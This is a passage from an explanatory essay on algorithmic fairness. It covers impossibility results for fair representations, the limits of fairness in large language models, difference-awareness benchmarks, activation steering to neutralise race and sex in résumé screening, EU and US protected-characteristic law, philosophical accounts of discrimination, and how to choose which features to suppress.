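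To prevent this, the share of repayers who would stay must be the same in both groups, and so must the share of non-repayers who would stay. Employers could misuse the answers about repayment in the same way, so the share who would repay must also be the same in both groups, both among people who would stay and among people who would not. Together these four shares determine the proportions of people who would do both, only one, or neither, so those proportions must also be the same in A and B. The two groups then have equal base rates for both tasks.

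Lechner and colleagues conclude that if base rates differ between groups for at least one of two different tasks, no representation can allow perfect predictions in both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds in both. Their theorem as stated omits one exception. If the second task is the reverse of the first, such as predicting default instead of repayment, a single label is enough for perfect predictions in both and can't be used to violate equalized odds in either.

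The theorem is about protection from misuse. A bank that used the correct answers for the right task would make no errors, so it would satisfy equalized odds. If base rates differ, predictive parity can't be guaranteed even for one task, because no cleaning of the data can stop a bank from approving everyone.

### What a data owner can still promise

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, asked what remains possible when the population stays the same but the task is unknown. Their example is a company that sells records of people's online behaviour, which buyers might use to predict loan defaults, sexual orientation or political views.

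Shen and colleagues' answer depends on two measurements of the cleaned records. One is how much the two groups' records differ, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The other is how well the records separate people who have the predicted property from those who don't. They proved that if the groups look nearly alike and the records predict the property nearly perfectly, seven measures of unfairness all stay close to their lowest possible values. These include gaps in approval rates, error rates and calibration. The largest possible unfairness grows in proportion to how far the two measurements are from their ideal values.

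A cleaned record can hide a person's group and still allow discrimination. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group would repay, and the cleaned record is a single letter. In A, everyone who would repay gets X and everyone else gets Y, while in B the letters are swapped. Half of each group has an X, so the letter does not reveal a person's group. But a bank that lends only to people with an X approves every creditworthy person in A and none in B. Shen and colleagues' guarantee excludes this case because the letter does not predict repayment in the population as a whole.

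When base rates differ, the two aims conflict. If the records predicted repayment perfectly in the lending example, 50% of A and 35% of B would look like repayers, so the groups would have to differ by at least 0.15. The owner can then offer only approximate fairness, and only for tasks whose outcomes the records predict well. In experiments on tables of personal data and images, including faces, predictions the researchers had not planned for became fairer. But Shen and colleagues assume that the population does not shift, so they don't contradict Lechner and colleagues.

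### Tasks that nobody listed

A single large language model, such as one behind ChatGPT, may screen résumés, edit emails and answer medical questions. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main definitions of fairness and argues that none can make such a model fair in general.

Group-blindness fails because ordinary text, like a résumé, is full of clues to group membership, and removing them can distort the text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and therefore had an easy trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" would also remove the hint that she visited Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

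Statistical criteria such as equalized odds are measured on a particular population. A court can test a risk score on the defendants in its own county, but a language model has no single population to test on. Its developer would have to consider every combination of population, use and protected characteristic. Treating similar individuals similarly would require a separate measure of similarity for each task, and counterfactual fairness would require a separate causal diagram for each. Researchers struggle to agree on either even for lending alone.

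Fair representations are hard to use for every task because one task needs information that another should ignore. A lender may have good reason to remove information about sex, but a doctor asking about pregnancy needs it.

Some definitions also protect the people who supply information. For example, a search engine might have to give San Francisco coffee shops an equal chance of appearing in its results. But a language model asked how to roast coffee beans can answer from what it learned on websites without sending visitors to any of them, so the websites' exposure is equal only because it is zero.

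Developers often connect several models, and Anthis and colleagues point out that combining two fair systems can produce an unfair one. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who pass two screening programs, and each program passes half of the men and half of the women. If both programs pass the same men but different women, half of the men get an interview and no women do.

### Which of these limits are proved

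*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* mostly shows that nobody can guarantee fairness across all tasks, or even check for it, which is weaker than showing that no model could be fair. Despite its title, the paper contains no new impossibility theorem. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that new definitions might avoid the problems.

However, the proven conflicts between statistical criteria still apply within each task. Lechner and colleagues' result on shifting populations also implies that any model that judges résumés one at a time, makes no random choices, and neither accepts nor rejects everyone will violate demographic parity for some pool of applicants.

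The theorem about two tasks is harder to apply to a language model, because it concerns one set of cleaned records that must be safe whoever uses it, while a language model also receives a description of the task. The model could in principle use one rule for loans and another for jobs, and if it predicted both outcomes perfectly, it would satisfy equalized odds in both. No theorem rules out a model that adapts its treatment of groups sensibly to each request. Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in context, though they worry that a model asked to enforce fairness would still have its own blind spots.

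### When ignoring groups is a mistake

A general-purpose model that was non-discriminatory for every task would have to distinguish tasks where group membership matters from tasks where it doesn't. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini varied the race and sex of people in its images even when asked for soldiers or politicians from historical settings where nearly all were white men.

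In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a test for this kind of mistake. They had reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. Their own test has eight parts, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

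Four parts concern facts, including American law. One question is which item a shop may forbid, a baseball cap or a hijab, if it bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads. The right answer is the cap, because employers must reasonably accommodate religion. The other four concern values, such as whether a remark stereotyping one group does more harm than the same remark about another.

Wang and colleagues use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction between groups that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness falls when the model draws distinctions where it should not. If a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 questions that don't, its difference awareness is 60% and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%.

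Of ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on existing fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. They rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests, where random guessing would score 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues tried four published instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, and difference awareness, the ability to recognise differences, fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences increased difference awareness, but also led them to draw distinctions in the wrong places.

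For the five models where Wang and colleagues could make the comparison, training to follow instructions improved both scores. The problem came from instructions added after that training, so these results don't show that training models to be fair causes it.

Some of the "right" answers are also debatable. One part of the test assumes that employers should make a greater effort to recruit black management analysts, which an opponent of affirmative action would reject. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users choose the parts whose values they share. The legal questions reflect American law at the end of 2024 and will need updating as it changes.

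Newer models still tend to treat groups alike by default. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of asking ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the questions in the four parts about values. Asking a model to decide whether group differences mattered before it answered produced the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and part.

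But much of the error moved to the first step. Differences mattered in exactly half of the questions, yet GPT-5.6-Luna answered that they did in 97% of those about affirmative action and only 11% of those about cultural appropriation. One older model, Llama-3-8B, answered that they did in at least 98% of the questions on every subject. A model that almost always gives this answer will do well on a score that counts only the questions where differences matter, so the improvement probably overstates how well the models recognized when they do. On two of the four subjects, giving models the right answer to the first step hardly changed their final decisions.

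### Removing race and sex from inside a model

Instructions are also unreliable for tasks where group membership should not matter. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no debiasing instruction it tested consistently stopped existing biases from carrying over across models. An alternative is to change the model's internal calculations, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring experiments.

While a language model reads a résumé, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for texts about black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. They then adjusted the numbers as the model read each résumé, so that every candidate had the same value along each direction, halfway between the two groups' averages. If texts about black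 people averaged 2 along the race direction and texts about white people averaged 6, every candidate would get a 4.

In Mistral Small 24B, adding details about the employer widened the gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of black candidates, and the adjustment then reduced it to nearly zero. Across the four open models tested, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The method also worked when a résumé revealed race only through membership of a college alumni network, although the directions it used came from invented texts that signalled race more openly.

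The adjustment had side effects. The table shows each model's score on a broad knowledge test and the share of candidates it accepted in the realistic hiring test, before and after the adjustment.

| Model | Knowledge test | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 40% → 33% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 80% → 79% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83% → 87% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 54% → 67% |

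Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to bias correction. That can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points before rounding. Even if the adjustment had closed a 12-point race gap and a 12-point sex gap solely by raising acceptance rates for the less favoured groups, the average would have risen by only 12 points. So the adjustment seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

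The experiment covered only two races, two sexes and one kind of decision, and the résumés usually came without a detailed job description. But it weakens one of Anthis and colleagues' arguments. They argued that a model fair for every task would need changes that applied only during a particular task, and that existing methods could not make such changes precisely enough. Karvonen and Marks' method adjusts the model while it is running and doesn't alter the stored model, so an operator could switch the adjustment on for hiring and off for a question about pregnancy.

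The operator would still have to decide which characteristics to neutralise for each task. An employer screening résumés might want to remove religion as well as race and sex. But a model that had lost all information about religion could not explain why a shop that bans headwear has to allow a hijab but not a baseball cap.

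## If not every discriminatory feature can be suppressed, which should be?

An employer who wants a model to ignore race, sex and religion when screening résumés has chosen to protect some characteristics and not others, since people can also be turned down for jobs because of their age, accent, disability or home town. Every classification system requires a choice like this, because no useful but fallible system can be fair to every possible group, as Stewart proved for several common criteria. Somebody has to decide which characteristics to protect, such as race or age, and which recorded features, such as postcode or savings, the system should do without to protect them.

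### Closed and open lists

Some laws protect only the characteristics they list. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* section, the core of Title VII, bars employers from firing people or refusing to hire them because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress dealt with age and disability in separate statutes.

The European Union's directives are also closed lists, but what they cover depends on the setting. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, in *Fair Enough?*, most of whom work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, set out the main ones:

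| Directive | Characteristics | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Race Equality (2000) | race and ethnic origin | work, social protection, healthcare, education, goods and services |
| Employment (2000) | religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | work |
| Gender Access (2004) | gender | goods and services |
| Gender Equality (2006) | gender | work |

None of these four directives would stop a bank from refusing someone a loan because of their religion, though other EU or national rules may.

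Even when a characteristic is on the list, the groups to compare may be undefined. Suppose a bank approves 30 of 100 applicants aged 18 to 25, 210 of 300 aged 26 to 40, and 240 of 400 over 40. An auditor who compares applicants aged 40 and under with those over 40 finds a 60% approval rate in both groups, although the bank approves only 30% of those aged 18 to 25.

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, genetic features, property, disability or age, so its list is open. But according to the official explanation on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21* page, it applies only to EU bodies, and to member states when they implement EU law. The lists that bind private employers are closed.

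Karsten Kaltoft's union blamed his obesity for his dismissal by a Danish municipality. In *Case C-354/13* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union found no general principle of EU law against discrimination on grounds of obesity. A legal commentary, *Case C-354/13 Kaltoft v Municipality of Billund*, explains that the court treats the Employment Directive's list of protected grounds as exhaustive and will not extend it by analogy. Disability is on the list, and obesity could count as one if it limited someone's work over a long period, so Kaltoft's best hope was to claim protection on that ground.

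With a closed list of protected traits, a bank at least knows which comparisons to run, whereas nobody can test a system against an endless list. Finland's constitution avoids this problem by forbidding different treatment "without an acceptable reason" because of sex, age, health or anything else that concerns the person. Lawmakers then don't have to foresee every trait, but somebody has to decide which reasons are acceptable.

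### Six principles and four hard cases

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several principles for deciding which traits deserve protection. Four cases help to test them:

- An employer turns away people with green eyes on a whim.
- A landlord refuses a tenant because of her religion.
- A life insurer charges a 70-year-old more than a 30-year-old.
- A bank refuses an applicant because he is poor.

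Most people would condemn the landlord and accept the insurer's prices. They would probably find the employer's rule unfair but hesitate to call it discrimination, and they would disagree about the bank. The table gives one reading of whether each principle counts against each decision, though several entries are arguable.

| A system should not use a trait if... | Eye colour | Religion | Age in insurance | Poverty |
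|---|---|---|---|---|
| people did not choose it | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| it is irrelevant to the task | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| it marks a socially salient group | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| using it demeans people | No | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| using it compounds a past injustice | No | Sometimes | No | Often |
| using it restricts a freedom people are owed | Hardly | Yes | Hardly | Sometimes |

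A principle based on choice explains what is wrong with the rule about green eyes, since nobody can change their eyes to get a job. But people can change their religion or marital status, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, and refusing someone because of either still seems discriminatory. The principle would also rule out the insurer's use of age, which nobody can change. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people aged 30 and 20 in 1,000 people aged 70 die in a given year. A policy that pays €100,000 then costs the insurer €100 a year for the younger customer and €2,000 for the older one. If equal numbers of each bought it, a single price would have to be €1,050, and few 30-year-olds would pay that.

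Relevance gives the expected answer about age and insurance, but it does not explain why sex is different. Women live longer than men on average, yet in 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the EU's court ruled that insurers may not charge men and women different premiums. Relevance can also depend on other people's prejudice. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, a restaurant owner would lose racist customers by hiring staff of a certain race. Race is then relevant to profit, but refusing to hire those people is still discrimination.

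The relevance principle is even weaker for a classification system. A feature that improves predictions is relevant to the task almost by definition, so the principle excludes only features that an accurate system would ignore anyway. It does not help decide which features to suppress when accuracy and equal treatment conflict.

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of group discrimination applies only to socially salient traits, such as religion but not eye colour. The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen objects that isolated, idiosyncratic discrimination can be wrong too. Software makes his objection more pressing. If one employer dislikes green eyes, green-eyed people can apply elsewhere. But if most employers used the same screening program and it marked green eyes down, most of them would turn green-eyed people away, and eye colour would soon become socially salient.

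Some philosophers would protect only disadvantaged groups instead of every salient one. They must then deny that an employer discriminates against a man by refusing him a job because he is a man, or explain why he is an exception. Their view may also protect too many groups. People with low intelligence are more often poor, but few would call a university discriminatory for selecting by intelligence.

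Hellman asks whether treating people differently demeans them, given the history of such treatment and the power of whoever does it. Firing a woman for her sex demeans her in a way that firing her for the number of syllables in her surname does not. This principle explains why the insurer's prices seem acceptable, because charging a 70-year-old more does not suggest that old people matter less. It is harder to apply to proxies. A lender could exclude most of a group by rejecting customers of a particular phone company, and because using that company has no conventional meaning, the rejections would not express anything demeaning about the group.

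Hellman has a separate principle for such indirect discrimination, which is that people should avoid compounding an earlier injustice. Suppose people in group B have few savings because banks and employers shut out their parents. A lender who refuses them for lack of savings compounds that injustice. The principle gives a clear reason to worry about some uses of poverty as a criterion. It does not cover a landlord who turns away the first member of a new religion to arrive in a town, because nobody has wronged her before. It may also apply too broadly, since past injustice has affected almost every feature that predicts repayment.

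The philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in three ways. It can keep a group in a subordinate position, deny people a basic good they need to take part in society as equals, or restrict what she calls deliberative freedom. This is the freedom to make decisions about one's life without constantly having to treat some trait as a drawback. A Muslim woman lacks it if she must consider how her headscarf will count against her every time she looks for a job or a flat. Someone rejected by a single employer for having green eyes hardly needs to think about their eye colour again, so a loss of deliberative freedom does not explain why that rejection is wrong.

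Moreau also holds that people have no right to this freedom when it unduly sets back others' interests. A bank could therefore refuse loans to poor applicants who would probably default, though perhaps it could not deny them a basic account. Her critics reply that restricted freedoms and missing goods matter only because they are part of a group's subordination.

Lippert-Rasmussen sorts theories of wrongful discrimination into those based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. He concludes that all three explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain ordinary direct discrimination, and he calls the prospects of a single account "bleak". If he is right, nobody can derive the list of protected characteristics from one principle. The legal lists fit this conclusion fairly well. Most of the principles in the table support protecting religion, and Title VII, the Employment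 Directive and the EU Charter all name it, though the other three directives do not. Both the principles and the laws differ on whether to protect age and poverty.

### Groups that no list protects

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) argues that current law misses groups created by software. Companies sort people into groups such as dog owners, video gamers, gamblers, single parents or "sad teens" to decide which advertisement to show or what price to offer. Programs also sort people by patterns that have no everyday name, found in data such as mouse movements or the pixels in a photograph. Wachter focuses on groups that do not overlap with race, sex or another protected characteristic, because lawyers can already treat an overlapping group as a proxy for that characteristic.

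Such groups usually fail the tests that lawyers use to decide whether to protect a new group. Dog owners chose to have dogs, no society has oppressed them, and owning a dog does not shape how people deal with one another across many parts of life. A lender who turns down people with jerky mouse movements also does not think they are morally inferior, which is the attitude that Wachter thinks the law condemns.

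Yet they can lose the same loans and jobs as people in protected groups. A student who wants to go to university can find out which grades count and work for them. An applicant refused because of her mouse movements doesn't know what to change, and next month's model may use different criteria. Wachter calls this artificial immutability, meaning that people could change the trait in principle but not in practice. She identifies five sources: opacity; vagueness; instability; involuntariness and invisibility; and the lack of any social concept for the group. Good decision criteria, by contrast, would be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable.

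Wachter thinks AI makes these standards effectively impossible to meet. That seems too pessimistic about lending, where a bank could publish a scorecard with ten familiar features and keep it for years. Her argument also supports rules about how systems decide more than it supports a longer list of protected groups. "People with jerky mouse movements" may exist as a group only inside one lender's model, and the group could disappear before any legislature could protect it. A rule requiring stable, published criteria would still help these people. It would do less for group B, because a published scorecard that relies on savings could still exclude most of them.

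### Which differences may stay

Protecting a characteristic does not necessarily mean removing every difference connected with it. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, proposed in 2011 to divide a gap between groups into a part that a legitimate feature explains and a part that it does not, and to remove only the unexplained part. This is called conditional non-discrimination. They illustrate it with an invented university:

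| | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, medicine | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Men, medicine | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Women, computer science | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Men, computer science | 800 | 360 | 45% |

Women apply more often to medicine, which is harder to enter, but the university also favours men in both subjects. The calculation separates the two effects:

1. The university accepts 190 of 1,000 women (19%) and 410 of 1,000 men (41%), a gap of 22 percentage points.
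2. Without bias, the acceptance rate in each subject would presumably lie between the present rates for women and men. Žliobaitė and colleagues take the midpoint, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science.
3. At those rates, the university would accept 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% of women and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36% of men.
4. Choice of subject therefore explains 12 points of the gap. The other 10 are unexplained, and the university should remove them.

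To remove all 22 points, the university would have to make the two subjects about equally easy to enter, or favour women over men within a subject.

The result depends on the midpoint in step 2. If each subject has to keep its present number of places, an unbiased university would accept 17% of all applicants to medicine and 43% to computer science. The explained part then rises to 15.6 points and the unexplained part falls to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues grant that fixed places may suit university admissions, but they warn that the present overall rates already reflect bias. The university accepts only 17% of applicants to medicine partly because it marks women down, and most of those applicants are women. Treating that figure as a fact about the subject therefore counts some of the bias against women as an effect of their choices.

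Someone must also decide which features may serve as explanations. In American census data that Žliobaitė and colleagues examined, a field that records whether someone is a "husband" or a "wife" accounts for much of the difference between men's and women's incomes because it effectively records their sex. Working hours are a better explanation, though a critic could ask why women work fewer paid hours. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to lawmakers or experts on the subject. People who use causal definitions must do the same when deciding which causal paths to permit.

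The choice of which explanations count as legitimate can determine how much of a gap is unexplained. In the lending example, the bank approves 50% of A and 25% of B, and treats everyone with the same score alike. If scores are a legitimate explanation, they account for the whole gap. If they are not legitimate, because they reflect B's exclusion from good jobs, all 25 percentage points are unexplained.

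### Naming the permitted variables

Lawmakers could decide this in advance by listing the features a system may use instead of those it may not. Regoli and colleagues suggest this for sensitive areas such as hiring. Society would agree that certain features are relevant to the task and accept any disparities that result from using them.

A looser proposal allows the system to use any data, as long as group membership makes no difference among people who have the same permitted features, T:

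P(D = 1 | T, G = A) = P(D = 1 | T, G = B)

If a bank may consider income and past defaults, people in A and B with the same income and default history must have the same chance of a loan. An auditor can check this from a record of decisions without understanding the model that made them.

The condition can also expose discrimination that doesn't show up in averages. *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of an advertisement for expensive housing that is shown to white people with high incomes and black people with low incomes. If half of each group has a high income, half of each group sees the advertisement, so demographic parity holds. But a comparison of people with the same income would show that, among those who can afford the housing, only white people see the advertisement.

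The main objection is that many permitted variables together can reconstruct the forbidden one. Suppose lawmakers permit 25 yes-or-no facts like those in the earlier example of proxies, each more common in B than in A. A bank that refused everyone for whom at least 13 were true would turn away about 98% of B and 2% of A. The bank would still pass the test perfectly, because it would make the same decision for any two people with the same 25 answers.

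Checking each variable separately would not prevent this. Suppose half of each group rents and half owns, and half of each group lives in the north. In A, all the renters live in the north and all the owners in the south, while in B the reverse is true. Neither housing status nor region alone gives any clue to someone's group, but together they identify it with certainty. Dutta and colleagues call such information synergistic. They argue that a company should not be able to excuse using it merely because one of the two features is on the permitted list.

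Dutta and colleagues accept some exemptions, such as seniority in setting pay or a lifting test for firefighters. They also require any measure of unexcused discrimination to be zero if every feature is exempt, so their approach offers no protection against exempting too many features.

A short list is safer, and a regulator could test it as a whole by trying to predict people's groups from it, as in Feldman and colleagues' test for proxies. But it may leave out the records that would identify good borrowers in B.

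### Why features cannot be ranked one by one

Lechner and colleagues proved that there is no general way to rank features from most to least discriminatory and remove them in that order until the system is fair enough. A feature's effect on fairness, which they measure by equalized odds, depends on the other features in use. For almost any feature that does not by itself reveal people's group and outcome, there is one set of other features with which it makes an accuracy-seeking lender's decisions fairer, and another with which it makes them less fair.

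Suppose 12 people apply for loans, six from group A and six from group B. In each group, three would repay and three would default. One of the three who would repay has a landline, and so does one of the three who would default, so having a landline doesn't by itself predict either group or repayment. The bank lends to an applicant if more than half of the applicants with the same record would repay.

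With employment records, the bank approves everyone who would repay, but it also approves one applicant from B who will default. This applicant looks the same in the bank's records as two applicants from A who would repay. The applicant from B has a landline and the other two don't, so the bank could tell them apart if it also recorded landlines.

If the bank uses rent records instead, it makes that mistake and one more. A future defaulter from A who has no landline looks the same as two good applicants from B, who also have none. Recording landlines then corrects the mistake about B but not the one about A.

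| | False positive rates in A and B without landlines | With landlines |
|---|---|---|
| Employment records | 0% and 33% | 0% and 0% |
| Rent records | 33% and 33% | 33% and 0% |

The landline makes the bank's decisions more accurate in both cases, but it closes a gap in one and opens a gap in the other. (Lechner and colleagues print a 12-person example of their own, but it contains a slip: their feature makes decisions less fair beside both sets. The example here is a corrected version.)

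The effect of a feature also depends on who uses it. An extra feature never hurts someone looking for a fair rule, because they can ignore it. But it never reduces the damage that someone who wants to discriminate can do, and Lechner and colleagues show that two sets of features that are harmless on their own can allow complete discrimination when combined. A regulator might therefore reasonably let a trustworthy lender record postcodes but keep them from one with a history of excluding B.

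The regulator therefore can't decide whether the bank should drop postcode without knowing what else the bank records. It has to compare whole sets of features, and twenty optional features can form more than a million sets.

### Setting priorities

One system may be better for A and another for B, so comparing whole systems still requires a way to choose between them. Severity of harm is a natural place to start. A wrongful detention is worse than a bad film recommendation, so courts' risk scores deserve attention before recommendation services do. By the same standard, the best change to a single system is the one that prevents the most harm.

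Another standard gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged. Stewart suggests that the order in which we tackle biases might reasonably depend on past discrimination and current deprivation. Lippert-Rasmussen and the philosopher Richard Arneson similarly think discrimination is wrong partly because many small acts add up to a heavy burden on people who are already badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the objection that one employer's contribution may be too small to make any difference. That objection is less plausible for a scoring system that handles a million applications.

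These two standards can favor different choices for the bank. Suppose two of the features it uses seem unfair. One counts against people who have recently moved, which mostly affects A, and the other counts against people without a relative to guarantee the loan, which mostly affects B. Dropping either would lead the bank to approve some creditworthy people it now refuses, plus three people who would default. The bank is willing to give up 3 units of profit, which is enough to drop either feature but not both.

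| | Present rule | Drop recent moves | Drop guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people refused in A and B | 10 and 15 | 2 and 15 | 10 and 9 |
| Total | 25 | 17 | 19 |
| Approval rate among creditworthy people in A and B | 80% and 57% | 96% and 57% | 80% and 74% |
| Profit | 15 | 14 | 12 |

If every wrongful refusal does the same damage, severity of harm favours dropping recent moves, because that prevents eight refusals instead of six. But dropping recent moves would widen the gap between the groups from 23 percentage points to 39. Priority to the disadvantaged favours dropping the guarantor requirement, which would narrow the gap to 6 points. Hellman's principle about compounding injustice also supports dropping that requirement if people in B lack wealthy relatives because of past exclusion.

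If other lenders also turn away people in B, a refusal does them more damage, so severity of harm may favour them too, and the disagreement would then disappear. Otherwise, the bank has to decide how much extra weight to give to B. If preventing a refusal in B counts for w times as much as preventing one in A, dropping the guarantor requirement is better when 6w is greater than 8, which means w is above about 1.33. One could object that some people in A are poorer than some in B. A bank that cared about deprivation itself could give the extra weight to poor applicants in both groups.

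Another option is to start with overlaps between protected groups, since a system that is fair to every combination of race and sex is also fair by race and by sex. But Regoli and colleagues note that no one can test every combination, and ask which should come first. It is sensible to start with combinations that are large enough to measure and that other evidence suggests are disadvantaged. An auditor of the bank might check whether most of the creditworthy people it still refuses in B are women.

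Searching for a less discriminatory alternative sometimes avoids a hard choice. The bank could train many models, discard any that predict clearly worse than its present one, and choose the model with the smallest disparity from the rest. This approach fits Lechner and colleagues' result because it compares whole systems. American employers still have a legal reason to run such searches because private plaintiffs can sue over disparate impact, even though federal agencies have retreated from enforcement. With thousands of candidates, one model may look fair by luck, so the bank should test its choice on applicants it did not use in the search. If the bank had only its present scores, it would find no alternative, because every other rule earns less than 15 units. A search also can't determine which of two models to use when they help different groups.

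Regoli and colleagues conclude that most of these open questions are for society to settle and are not technical. A bank that picks a value for w in private decides alone how much B's disadvantage should count. A regulator could instead set the value publicly, after hearing from both groups, and let people challenge it. But small or unpopular groups have little influence over public decisions, so courts still need some power to hear people whom the lists leave out.

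The lists also need regular review. Stewart borrows another example from Sen, in which a ruler persecutes everyone born between nine and ten in the morning. Lawmakers would then have good reason to protect people from discrimination based on their hour of birth, and could drop the protection once the persecution and its effects had ended.
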